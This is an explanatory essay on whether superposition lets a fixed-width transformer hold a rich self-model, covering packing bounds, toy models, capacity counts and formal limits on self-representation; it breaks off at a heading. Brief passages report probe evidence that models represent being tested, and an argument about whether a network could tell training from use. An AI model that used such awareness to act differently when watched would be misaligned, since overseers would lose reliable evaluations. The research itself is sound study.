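# Whether sparsity and superposition allow rich self-representation in a fixed-width network

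## Width, features and what a self-representation would have to hold

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps one list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn, and the length of the list stays the same throughout. Some people argue that this fixed length leaves a language model no room for a rich model of itself, since the list already has to carry everything the model has worked out about the text. Whether they are right depends on how networks store information in such lists and how much a model of itself would need to contain.

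### The residual stream and its width

Researchers call the list of numbers at one token position the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and little else. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, computes something from them and adds the result back. The state after any layer is therefore the original encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where what one layer writes stays unless a later layer removes it.

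The layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, while feed-forward blocks, which consist of simple units called neurons, work on one position at a time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Any information a model computes about itself must therefore pass through the stream to reach later layers.

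The width of a network, written *d*, is the number of dimensions in this vector, or how many numbers it contains. Small models have a width in the hundreds, and large ones can reach the tens of thousands. DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion weights, has a width of 5,120, according to *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), a paper on chip design.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare the residual stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expect them to be in very high demand. One feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have therefore already written to the stream, and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading part of the stream and writing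 its negative.

### Features, sparsity and superposition

A feature is a property the network tracks, such as whether the text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat each feature as having its own direction in the *d*-dimensional space, which is more general than giving each feature its own number in the list. The state is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from the word vectors of older language systems, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

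A linear readout recovers a feature from such a sum by taking one more weighted sum, with the feature's own direction as the weights. A single neuron in the next layer can do this, and so can a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) to test whether they contain a given piece of information.

If all the directions are at right angles, every readout is clean. But a space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than that, along directions that are only nearly at right angles, and a high-dimensional space has room for a great many of those. The price is interference. With directions of length one, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split what a readout returns into signal and cross-talk, which for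 the simplest readout comes to:

reading of feature *i* = value of *i* + the sum, over every other feature *j*, of (overlap of *i* and *j*) × (value of *j*)

The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. A feature whose value is zero drops out of the sum, so for a given set of overlaps, the error depends on how many features are active (*k*), not on how many the network can represent (*m*). A state is sparse when *k* is far smaller than *m*. Elhage and colleagues measure sparsity for each feature, as the probability that it is zero on a given input. That probability is high for many features, such as one for dogs, since most sentences do not mention a dog.

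We can show all of this by hand with three features in a plane, which Shi and colleagues use as a worked example. Take three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of them overlap by −0.5. Suppose the features never take negative values, and each reading passes through a rectifier, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

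| Features active | State | Raw readings of A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose two dimensions hold three features, A, B and C, as equal-length arrows 120 degrees apart. When only A is active, B and C each pick up −0.5 from it, the rectifier sets both to zero, and all three values are recovered exactly. When two features are active, the values come out wrong, and a weak feature can disappear next to a strong one. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from no features being active. Small networks trained on sparse artificial data learn arrangements like this one without being designed to. In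 a real model the overlaps are usually much smaller than 0.5, but many more features may be active together.

There is no settled definition of a single feature, which matters for any argument that counts features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three candidates and lean towards calling something a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it, though they admit this definition is slightly circular.

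### Three things a network might represent about itself

A self-representation is information about the network's own state or dispositions, stored where the network can use it in later computation. A self-model is an organised set of self-representations that supports predictions or reports about the network. How much room a self-model needs depends almost entirely on which of three things it is meant to describe.

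A network's **weights** are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it computes. DeepSeek-V2 has about 46 million of them for every dimension of its residual stream, so the stream cannot hold a copy. A description could be shorter. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that to modify itself completely, a system would need a description adequate to cover its parameters and the mechanisms that run them, though it need not list every weight. They find no evidence that current models have such a description.

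**Its full current activations.** In DeepSeek-V2 the residual stream alone comes to 60 × 5,120 = 307,200 numbers per token, or about 1.3 billion over an input of 4,096 tokens, before counting anything inside the layers. Even the smallest version of the task fails if it means literal copying. The stream at one layer and one position has *d* numbers, and a separate copy beside the original would need another *d*. (There are also proofs that no system can hold a complete model of itself, which bear on the case that width is a limit.)

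A self-representation could hold **selected facts about the model's current state**, such as whether it is unsure, whether it is being tested, or what it is thinking about. A fact like this might need only a single direction, and researchers have found several candidate directions.

Of the things a self-representation would have to hold, uncertainty is the best documented. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions. At the last token before the model answers, linear probes explained up to 58% of the variance in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence and up to 39% of the variance in the confidence it stated in words. They explained almost nothing at the end of the question, before the answer options, so the signal must arise as the model processes the options. The model's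 confidence also drove its decisions to decline a question, which makes it a self-representation in the full sense because later computation uses it.

Other work finds more detail. *U-Space* (2026) describes a low-dimensional part of the residual stream that separates reasons for uncertainty, such as ambiguity, conflicting evidence and missing information. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a direction that encodes whether the model is on the right track.

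The evidence that models represent being tested is weaker. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open models for the difference between test questions and ordinary conversation. In each model the best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns, from experiments on one smaller model, that probes like these may be detecting the layout of benchmark questions. That concern applies here too, because although Heidari and colleagues derived their probe direction from matched pairs of prompts, they scored it on real users' chats and benchmark items, which differ in layout.

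*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of how activations can reflect what a model is thinking about. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it counted, its activations represented the concepts "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

A model whose activations contain the concept of love is representing love. To represent something about itself, it would need a further representation, such as "a thought about love", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* puts it. The paper notes that this further representation may capture only one property of the thought, for instance that it was unusual in the context. A self-representation can therefore be far smaller than the state it is about.

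Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes for six states, including evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability and perceived risk. The six directions were nearly at right angles to one another, with an average overlap below 0.06 and a largest overlap of 0.25. Two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but it does show that the six probes were not all reading the same signal.

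A more serious problem with the experiment is that Li and colleagues created the states by changing the prompt. A model counted as "unsure of its ability" if its prompt described it as a small model that often makes mistakes. A probe could succeed by detecting that description, even if the model had not assessed anything. One of the six states, the audience's expertise, was also easy to decode in most of the models, yet pushing activations along its direction barely changed their behaviour. Information that is present in the stream but unused does not count as a self-representation in the sense defined above.

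From here on, a *rich* self-model is one that contains many distinct, accurate facts about the network's current state in a form that later computation can use, while a *complete* self-model covers the weights or the full activations. A network could hold hundreds of true and useful facts about what it is doing without coming close to a complete description of itself.

### The bandwidth argument

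The argument that fixed width rules out a rich self-model runs as follows:

1. The state of the network at one layer and one token position consists of *d* numbers.
2. Each fact the network represents about itself takes up room in that state.
3. The same *d* numbers must also carry the task the network is working on.
4. The facts that a rich self-model would have to represent are at least as many as the dimensions.
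5. Therefore the state has no room for a rich self-model.

Premise 1 correctly describes the architecture, but the limit applies only to what is available at one position at one time. Attention heads can fetch information from earlier positions, so over a long text the network can draw on many times *d* numbers. Premise 2 has to be true in some sense, because a fact that changed none of the *d* numbers could not affect the layers above. Premise 3 is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had in mind when they expected bandwidth to be in high demand.

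Premise 4 is much weaker. It holds for a complete self-model, at least if each weight or activation counts as a separate fact, but nobody knows how many facts a rich self-model needs. At one dimension per fact, a model as wide as DeepSeek-V2 could store 500 facts about itself in less than a tenth of its residual stream's dimensions, and 500 accurate facts would already be a rich self-model by most standards.

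Even if premise 4 is granted, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 2 is only that a fact takes up room, but the argument also relies on a hidden premise that each fact uses up a whole dimension, which nothing else can then occupy. This is false in superposition, and the three arrows in the plane are a counterexample. A new fact stored in superposition interferes somewhat with whatever else is active at the same time, and causes no interference while it is inactive. Counting dimensions therefore cannot settle the question. The answer depends on how many facts about itself a network would need active at once, on top of the features it is using for the task, and on whether later layers could still read them.

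There are three main positions on whether a fixed-width network can hold a rich self-representation. The most optimistic is that superposition provides enough room, because a network can store far more features than it has dimensions, and only a few of them, about itself or anything else, need to be active at a time. The second is that width still limits self-representation, because the features a network must read and compute with at the same time interfere with one another, and a self-model would add more of them. The third is that a compressed self-model is enough, because a few well-chosen facts can replace a full description. On this view, learning to model itself may even make a network easier to describe. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) reports that networks became simpler when they learned to predict their own internal states.

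## The case that superposition makes room for a rich self-model

The optimistic position is based on the large number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a network can store a million features in a few thousand dimensions, it can also store ten thousand features about itself using almost no extra space.

### How many directions fit

Oveis Gharan's lecture notes *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction* (2021) give a short proof that uses randomly chosen directions instead of carefully arranged ones. A coin toss sets each of a direction's *d* coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d, so every direction is a vector of length one.

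The overlap of two such vectors is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. Each product is +1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so the sum is a random walk of *d* steps, each of length 1/d. Such a walk typically ends about √d steps from its start. The typical overlap is therefore √d × 1/d = 1/√d, which shrinks as the width grows.

Some pairs will overlap by more than this, and with many directions there are a great many pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the chance that one given pair overlaps by more than some tolerance ε, in either direction:

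chance for one pair ≤ 2 × exp(−dε²/2)

A set of *m* directions contains fewer than m²/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair fails cannot be larger than the sum of the chances for each pair, a step called the union bound. This gives:

chance that any pair fails < m² × exp(−dε²/2)

If the right-hand side is 1 or less, then a random draw has some chance of producing no bad pairs at all, so at least one such set of directions must exist. Solving for *m* gives the packing result:

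m ≤ exp(dε²/4)

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists *d* = 4,096 as the width of LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, two open language models. Suppose a network of that width stores *m* = 1,000,000 features. The typical overlap is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. There are about 500 billion pairs, and the formula gives a largest overlap of √(4 × ln *m* / *d*) = √(4 × 13.8 / 4,096), or about 0.12. Every pair is therefore between 83 and 97 degrees apart. Such a set is easy to find, since all the overlaps among a million random directions stay within 0.12 at least 84% of the time.

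A more careful arrangement could reduce the overlap of the worst pair, but only up to a point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the classical Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions.

The number of directions depends very strongly on both the tolerance and the width:

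| Largest overlap allowed | Directions guaranteed at *d* = 4,096 | Directions guaranteed at *d* = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 167 |
| 0.10 | 28,000 | 780 million |
| 0.12 | 2.5 million | 6.4 trillion |
| 0.15 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

Doubling the width squares the count. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, which can be far below the number of directions actually possible. The top row shows this, since the 4,096 coordinate axes already have no overlap at all. At a width of 768, the formula guarantees only 6 directions with overlaps below 0.1, while Luisto estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand are achievable in practice.

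The number of almost perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension. UC Irvine's *Homework 6* (2022) asks students to prove this for angles between 89 and 91 degrees. But by the formula above, a million directions that close to perpendicular would need about 180,000 dimensions, far more than any of the models Luisto lists has. The case for ample room at realistic widths therefore depends on networks tolerating overlaps of around 0.1.

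Readouts can easily tolerate small overlaps between features when only one feature is active. If that feature has a value of 1, its own readout returns 1 and every other readout returns at most 0.12. Princeton University's *The Physics of Representations*, a chapter from a course on deep learning, describes how a neuron can remove this interference. The neuron adds a negative bias to the reading and then applies a rectifier. If the bias is larger in magnitude than the interference but smaller than the signal, the neuron responds only when its own feature is present. Reading one feature takes 4,096 multiplications whether the state stores a thousand features or a million, because the computation depends only on the width. When many features are active, the small overlaps add up, and the packing result does not cover that case.

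The directions in trained networks are not random either. Luisto measured the overlaps between the vectors that language models assign to each token before any processing. The average overlap was 0.27 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT, a small model for reading text, whereas random vectors would average about zero. This is weaker evidence against near-perpendicular packing than it might seem, because a token's vector is probably a mixture of many features, as Luisto suggests, and two tokens can overlap by sharing some of them.

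### What small networks learn when features are rare

Geometry alone does not show that training would find such an arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with toy models, networks small enough to inspect completely. The idea of superposition was older, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern form to work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors networks use to represent items such as words or images. It credits the toy models with showing explicitly that superposition happens in at least some networks.

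Each input in these experiments is a list *x* of *m* invented features. A feature is zero with a set probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix of weights *W*, which compresses it into *d* numbers, and then tries to recover the original list using the same weights in reverse, a bias *b* and a rectifier (ReLU):

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

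Training reduced the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers assigned to it. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, so the researchers could see exactly which features a network had kept and how those features overlapped.

In the best-known experiment, the network had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions:

| How often each feature is zero | What the network stores |
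|---|---|
| Never (dense) | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite arrows |
| 90% of the time | All five features, as a pentagon |

With dense features, the network gives each of the top two features a dimension and discards the other three, as the bandwidth argument would predict. As the features become rarer, it stores more of them, until all five fit. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon overlap by 0.31, so an active feature produces a positive reading for its neighbours, which a rectifier alone would let through. At this level of sparsity, the network begins to learn negative biases, which subtract this unwanted reading.

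The rectifier turns out to be essential. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks without one, and these never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the data. For that simpler network, the error comes to roughly:

error ≈ sum over features of importance × (1 − length²)² + sum over pairs of importance × overlap²

The left-hand sum falls as the network stores more features at full length, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. Without a rectifier, the overlap from an extra feature always adds at least as much error as storing the feature removes. With a rectifier, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active, as with the three arrows at 120 degrees. As features get rarer, a larger share of the inputs with any active features have exactly one. With five features that are each zero 90% of the time, that share is 80%.

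The switch between the two strategies is abrupt. To study it, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They varied how often the features were active and made the second feature anywhere from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. They trained ten networks at each setting. The networks either ignored the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored it in the opposite direction to the first. Sharp boundaries separated these outcomes, and a calculation of the best possible solution showed the same boundaries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change, like water freezing.

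A simplified version from Shi and colleagues shows why rarity matters. Let each of two features be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only one of them and treats the other as always 0, the expected squared error is *p*. If it stores them as opposite arrows, it makes a mistake only when both are active, because they cancel and it misses both, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half, and it reduces the error by a larger factor as *p* falls. For features that are active 1% of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

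Larger toy networks behaved in much the same way, including one with 80 features and 20 dimensions. But the number of features they learned grew only in proportion to the width, not exponentially as in the packing result. This is because each toy feature has a fixed chance of being active, so a network that stores twice as many features also has twice as many active at once. The exponential count is useful only if the number of active features stays roughly constant as the number stored grows.

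Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings carry over to real networks, but some evidence from language models fits them. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if a model represents many more features than it has dimensions (d), the squared overlaps between features should average 1/d, as they do for random directions, and the model's prediction error should fall in proportion to 1/d. Across a set of open language models, the error fell as roughly 1/d^0.91. That is close to the prediction, but other explanations could produce a similar curve, and the overlaps they examined were in the final step, which turns the model's state into predictions about the next token.

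### From features of the text to facts about the network

The packing result does not depend on what the features represent. A direction for "the text mentions a dog" takes up as much room as one for "this answer contradicts my previous one". Many facts about a network are also rarely true. At most points in a text, a model has not just contradicted itself, is not retrieving two conflicting dates for the same event, and is not handling a request it declined earlier, so features for these facts would be zero nearly all the time.

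Suppose the network in the running example adds 10,000 facts about itself to its million existing features, twenty times the 500 that would make a self-model rich by most standards. If each fact needed its own dimension, they would take up more than twice the network's width. In superposition, the number of dimensions needed depends on ln *m*, which rises from 13.816 to 13.826. The bound on the largest overlap rises from 0.11615 to 0.11620, and keeping it unchanged would take about three more dimensions.

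The argument also holds for a much larger self-model. With a million self-facts, as many as all the other features combined, the bound rises only from 0.116 to 0.119, and about 200 extra dimensions would cancel the increase. Considering storage alone, a fixed width is almost no obstacle to a rich self-model.

Combinations of features make the self-model richer still. Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise superposition as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than stored features, and far fewer stored features than patterns of active features. If exactly ten of the 10,000 self-facts are true at a time, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of ten. A network could therefore describe its current state very specifically with only ten active features.

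Sharing should also cause few errors. If a self-fact and a task feature point in opposite directions, and each is independently active on one token in a thousand, they will interfere on only one token in a million.

Self-facts may not be independent, though. A model that is unsure of an answer is also more likely to be guessing, to be close to declining and to be about to contradict itself, so these features may often be active together. Shi and colleagues note that features which rarely occur together can share opposite directions with little interference, while those that often occur together may need to be kept apart. Training can adapt to such correlations, as it did in the toy models by arranging correlated features differently. But the calculation for independent features probably underestimates how much interference sharing would cause in a real self-model.

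A network with room for facts about itself will not necessarily store them. In the toy experiment with features that were zero 80% of the time, the network used superposition and still discarded the least important feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats this as a separate regime, partial representation, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions but discards others. A language model would keep a fact about itself only if the fact improved its performance in training. Some facts evidently do, such as the confidence signal that helps determine whether Gemma 3 27B answers a question, but nobody has shown that thousands of others would.

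The mathematics and the toy experiments show that a network can store many more sparse features than it has dimensions, but they don't address self-models. Extending this result to facts about the network itself is a natural inference, though no published work appears to make it explicitly. The closest discussion is a forum post, *Superposition, Self-Modeling, and the Path to AGI*, which reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that when each neuron helps represent many concepts, a network cannot cleanly separate its own functions, so its self-model will be inaccurate, and the errors will compound if it models itself repeatedly. As a remedy, the post proposes having the model write its whole state into its context, the text it can look back on.

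The post contains no experiments or calculations to support this. Its point about separating functions seems too strong, because a later layer can extract one fact about the state with a single weighted sum, without decomposing the whole state. The worry about compounding errors is more serious, because the packing result covers storing features but not computing with them repeatedly.

### What the position needs to be true

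The calculation for 10,000 self-facts works only if they are sparse. If each is true on one token in a thousand, about ten will be active at a time. If each is true half the time, about 5,000 will be active, more than the network's number of dimensions, and their small overlaps will add up to too much interference. Some facts about a network, such as how confident it is, might be active on every token.

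The facts must also be readable while the network performs its task. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish two claims that people often treat as one: that a network stores its features as directions, and that a linear readout can recover them. The packing result supports the first claim, but the second depends on how many other features are active at the same time, including the task features that would share the space with a self-model.

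Finally, a fact such as "this answer contradicts my previous one" can be part of a self-model only if later layers can combine it with other features, for example to work out which of the two answers to correct.

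## The case that width still limits self-representation

The number of nearly perpendicular directions determines how many different features a network can store. People who think width still limits self-representation can fully accept calculations of that number. They argue that a network has to use its self-model while it works, so it is limited by how much information its state carries at that moment. Superposition increases the number of features available to the network without increasing how many are active at once.

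### Counting bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Take the running example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, and suppose that 40 of them are active, which is roughly as many as simple linear readouts can reliably pick out at this width. Identifying one feature out of a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, and a list of 40 takes 797 bits. But a list also has an order, which carries no information here. Ignoring the order saves log₂ 40!, or about 159 bits:

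bits to identify the active features = log₂(*m* choose *k*) ≈ 797 − 159 ≈ 640

If each active feature has one of 16 possible strengths, that adds 4 bits per feature, or 160 bits in total. The state then carries about 800 bits.

If every number varied freely, the same 4,096 dimensions would hold 16,384 bits at an assumed 4 bits per dimension, about 20 times as much as a sparse code. There are far fewer sparse codes than dense states of the same width, so a sparse code cannot copy a dense state.

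Storing more features barely increases the information a sparse state can carry. Doubling the number stored from one million to two million adds one bit per active feature, or 40 bits in total when 40 are active. Adding 10,000 features for facts about the network itself adds just over half a bit in total. The state needs more active features to carry substantially more information, and if only 40 can be active, each one that represents a fact about the network takes a place that a task feature could have used.

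Suppose ten of the 40 active features are drawn from 10,000 facts the network stores about itself. Together with their strengths, these ten carry about 150 bits. The other 30 carry about 610 bits about the task, down from 800. A self-model that takes almost no space to store displaces nearly a quarter of the information about the task.

This version of the bandwidth argument no longer assumes that each fact needs its own dimension, but it depends heavily on the limit of 40. That limit comes from the difficulty of reading features that interfere with one another. The bit count alone would allow about 1,070 active features before their description exceeded 16,384 bits. A network can also activate different self-facts at different tokens, rather than all at once, and use attention to retrieve them.

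### How much a model can read from one vector

The figure of 4 bits per dimension is an assumption, but researchers have measured something close to it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a text and optimised it until a language model could reproduce the text from it, leaving the model's weights unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, a single vector was enough for 1,568 tokens at an accuracy of at least 99%.

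That number overstates what the vector holds, since a language model can guess much of an ordinary text without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction averaged 4,866 bits for passages from books and 4,541 bits for random words, or a little over one bit per dimension.

| Contents of a 4,096-dimensional vector | Bits |
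|---|---|
| 40 active features out of a million, with strengths | about 800 |
| 500 self-facts, all held at once at 4 bits each | 2,000 |
| Text that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from an optimised vector | about 4,900 |
| Every dimension at 4 bits | 16,384 |
| Every dimension at 16 bits, a common numerical precision | 65,536 |

Even by the measured figure, a dense vector can carry about six times as much as the sparse code. The 500 facts that would make a self-model rich would fit easily in the dense vector but need more than twice the sparse code's capacity. However, the experiment measured what the model could recover from an input vector, and a state in the middle of the network may hold more or less.

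Information that fits in a vector may also be hard to use. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stricter standard, adding tokens one at a time and stopping when the model could no longer reproduce the text perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B still recovered about 4,400 bits on average.

They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with an optimised vector in front of the original text. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 62% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Putting a random vector there instead did little harm. On a test that required the model to generate its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero when they compressed the whole prompt.

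People who think width is a limit could take this as a warning about filling the state with a self-model, but it would be a mistake to blame the damage on how full the vectors were.

 

The model's attention was unusually concentrated on the vector whether the vector held 32 tokens or 512, which suggests that the problem came from how the optimisation had shaped the vectors. The model had also never trained with such vectors, whereas a network that developed its own self-model would learn to use it.

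Tarasov and colleagues found that capacity depends on depth as well as width. They cut Qwen3-8B, another open model, down to its first few layers and retrained it briefly. The model could recover 119 tokens from a vector with one layer, 625 with eight layers, and 774 with all 36. Later layers evidently help decode the information. A densely coded self-representation that forms near the end of a network may therefore have little use, because few layers remain to decode it.

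### Different states with the same self-description

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proves that a system whose self-model has finite capacity must have distinct internal states that its self-model represents identically. The proof is a form of the pigeonhole principle. If there are more states than descriptions, at least two states must share a description. In the running example, dense states take 16,384 bits and sparse descriptions take 800, so an average of 2¹⁵⁵⁸⁴ dense states would share each sparse description.

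Fagan also shows that a self-model cannot always predict what the system will do next. Two states with the same self-description can develop differently, because small differences grow or because of chance. Suppose a language model is choosing between two dates, and its self-model represents only that it is unsure. In one state the model slightly favours 1912, and in another it slightly favours 1913. The self-model is the same in both cases, but the answers differ, and so does any text that builds on them.

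The pigeonhole argument does not depend on Fagan's wider theory, which is speculative and extends to quantum measurement and gravity. The limit comes from coarse-graining, which means grouping many detailed states under one description. As Fagan points out, the argument does not rely on a paradox of self-reference.

The result rules out a complete self-model in these conditions, but the network can still have a rich one. A thermometer gives the same reading for many arrangements of air molecules, and the reading is still accurate and useful. Similarly, a self-model can give several states the same description if the network doesn't need to distinguish between them. Extra width does not remove the limit, since a wider state gives the self-model more room but also more to describe.

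The argument also requires the network to have more possible states than its self-model has descriptions, which need not be true if the state is sparse. Imagine a network with a million task features and another million features that each indicate whether one task feature is active. It could hold 20 active task features and the 20 matching indicators. The indicators don't need indicators of their own, because the two halves always match, so the indicators determine the whole state. Such a copy would halve the room for the task and add no new information, but it shows that copying is impossible only when the state is dense.

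### Why adding a monitor does not complete the self-model

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) prove that adding a component to monitor the rest of a network cannot give the network a complete self-model. Their assumptions are general enough to cover both brains and machines.

They start with a system that exchanges information with its environment only across a boundary. To extract anything meaningful from that boundary, the system needs a reference frame, a physical standard of comparison such as a metre stick. Their central theorem is that a system cannot use any of its reference frames to determine the size or full input-output behaviour of that frame or any other.

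In the proof, a reference frame that reads a given number of bits from the boundary generally needs more bits than that to implement, so it cannot access enough information to count its own parts. One component also cannot fully determine another, which is effectively part of its environment, because it can observe only what crosses the boundary between them. Fields and colleagues connect this to Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of input-output tests with finite resolution can establish what function a black box computes.

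Adding monitors to a network never gives it a complete self-model. A monitor can detect the signals that reach it, but it cannot fully determine how the network produced them or how the monitor itself works. A second monitor could track the first, but it would have the same limitations, and each added monitor is another part of the system that a complete self-model must cover.

Fields and colleagues apply the theorem to artificial neural networks. A unit's activation is available only to the units downstream of it, and each weight is available only to its own connection. No component has access to the whole architecture or to the function the network computes. They expect networks that explain their own behaviour to confabulate, as people do, giving plausible explanations that do not match the real causes.

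They also argue that a network cannot represent whether it is in training or in use. Even if engineers fed it a signal indicating the mode, the signal would be constant throughout training, the only time the weights change. This is a good reason to doubt that the network would learn to use the signal. But a language model could still infer its situation from the text it reads, if the text in training differs from the text in use.

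Fields and colleagues state that systems can still have self-models under the theorem, and that monitors can use models of the components they influence. The theorem rules out completing a self-model, or building or testing one purely from the system's own observations. A self-model has to be heuristic, and the system can learn it only under supervision from its environment. This hardly restricts a language model, because its training already provides that supervision.

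Fields and colleagues go further and call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory", but that does not follow from incompleteness. A self-model can be accurate about the few things it covers, and people outside the system can check it, as researchers did with the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B. The theorem also applies to systems of every size, including human brains, so it gives no reason to think fixed width in particular prevents a rich self-model.

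Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, proves that a program can output a complete description of its own code, though the description leaves out the program's running state.

Other limits concern depth. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) equates true introspection with full self-simulation, in which a system runs a model of its own self-modelling, nested to any depth. A transformer cannot do this in a single pass through its layers, because the number of layers is fixed. It can partly avoid the problem by generating text and reading it back, which moves some of the self-model out of the activations. But a rich self-model requires much less than full self-simulation. For example, a network can represent that its answer contradicts an earlier one without simulating itself at all.

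### Entangled features and compounding errors

The 2024 forum post that argues against self-modelling in superposition focuses more on how a network organises information than on how much it can hold. It proposes a trade-off in which dense superposition lets a network of a given size recognise more patterns but also entangles the functions that a self-model would have to tell apart.

Compounding errors, the post's other concern, could also be serious. If each round of self-modelling preserved 95% of the correct facts and nothing repaired the errors, about 60% would still be correct after ten rounds and 36% after twenty.

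Networks can correct some errors, however. A negative bias followed by a rectifier sets weak interference to zero, so small errors need not reach the next round. Errors can compound when interference is strong enough to pass the threshold, which is more likely when many features are active. A network also needs only one round to represent many useful facts about itself. For example, it can represent its own uncertainty without representing that it has done so.

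Training can also place self-relevant features where later layers can read them easily. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues gave more important features directions with less interference, and a language model could do the same for facts about itself that improved its performance. Reserving 100 dimensions for these facts would use 2.4% of a 4,096-dimension width. A linear probe can already read much of the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B.

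There is little direct evidence that training improves self-models in this way. The closest comes from *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), which studied synthetic networks that learned to predict the effects of disabling or replacing their own components. Their predictions improved with more experience of these interventions. But the learned self-model did not always outperform simpler methods, and a strategy for choosing informative interventions did no better than random choice. The researchers knew the structure of these networks in advance, and they caution that the results may not carry over to large modern ones. The study also measured only how well the networks predicted themselves, not where they stored the relevant features.

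A self-fact can be wrong even if it is stored in a clean direction, because some layer must first compute it from task features that are in superposition. For example, to detect that two retrieved dates conflict, a network has to read both dates through interference from other active features. If it misreads one of them, it will store a false self-fact where later layers can easily read it.

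## The case that a compressed self-model is enough

The number of self-facts that fit into one vector matters less if a self-model can be short and spread across several places. People who hold this third position can accept that only a few self-facts can be active at one token position, but they argue that a useful self-model leaves most things out and that a network can simplify itself so that it needs a shorter description. A transformer also has a separate vector for each token and can reread text it has written, so no single vector has to hold the whole self-model.

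### Networks that learn to be predictable

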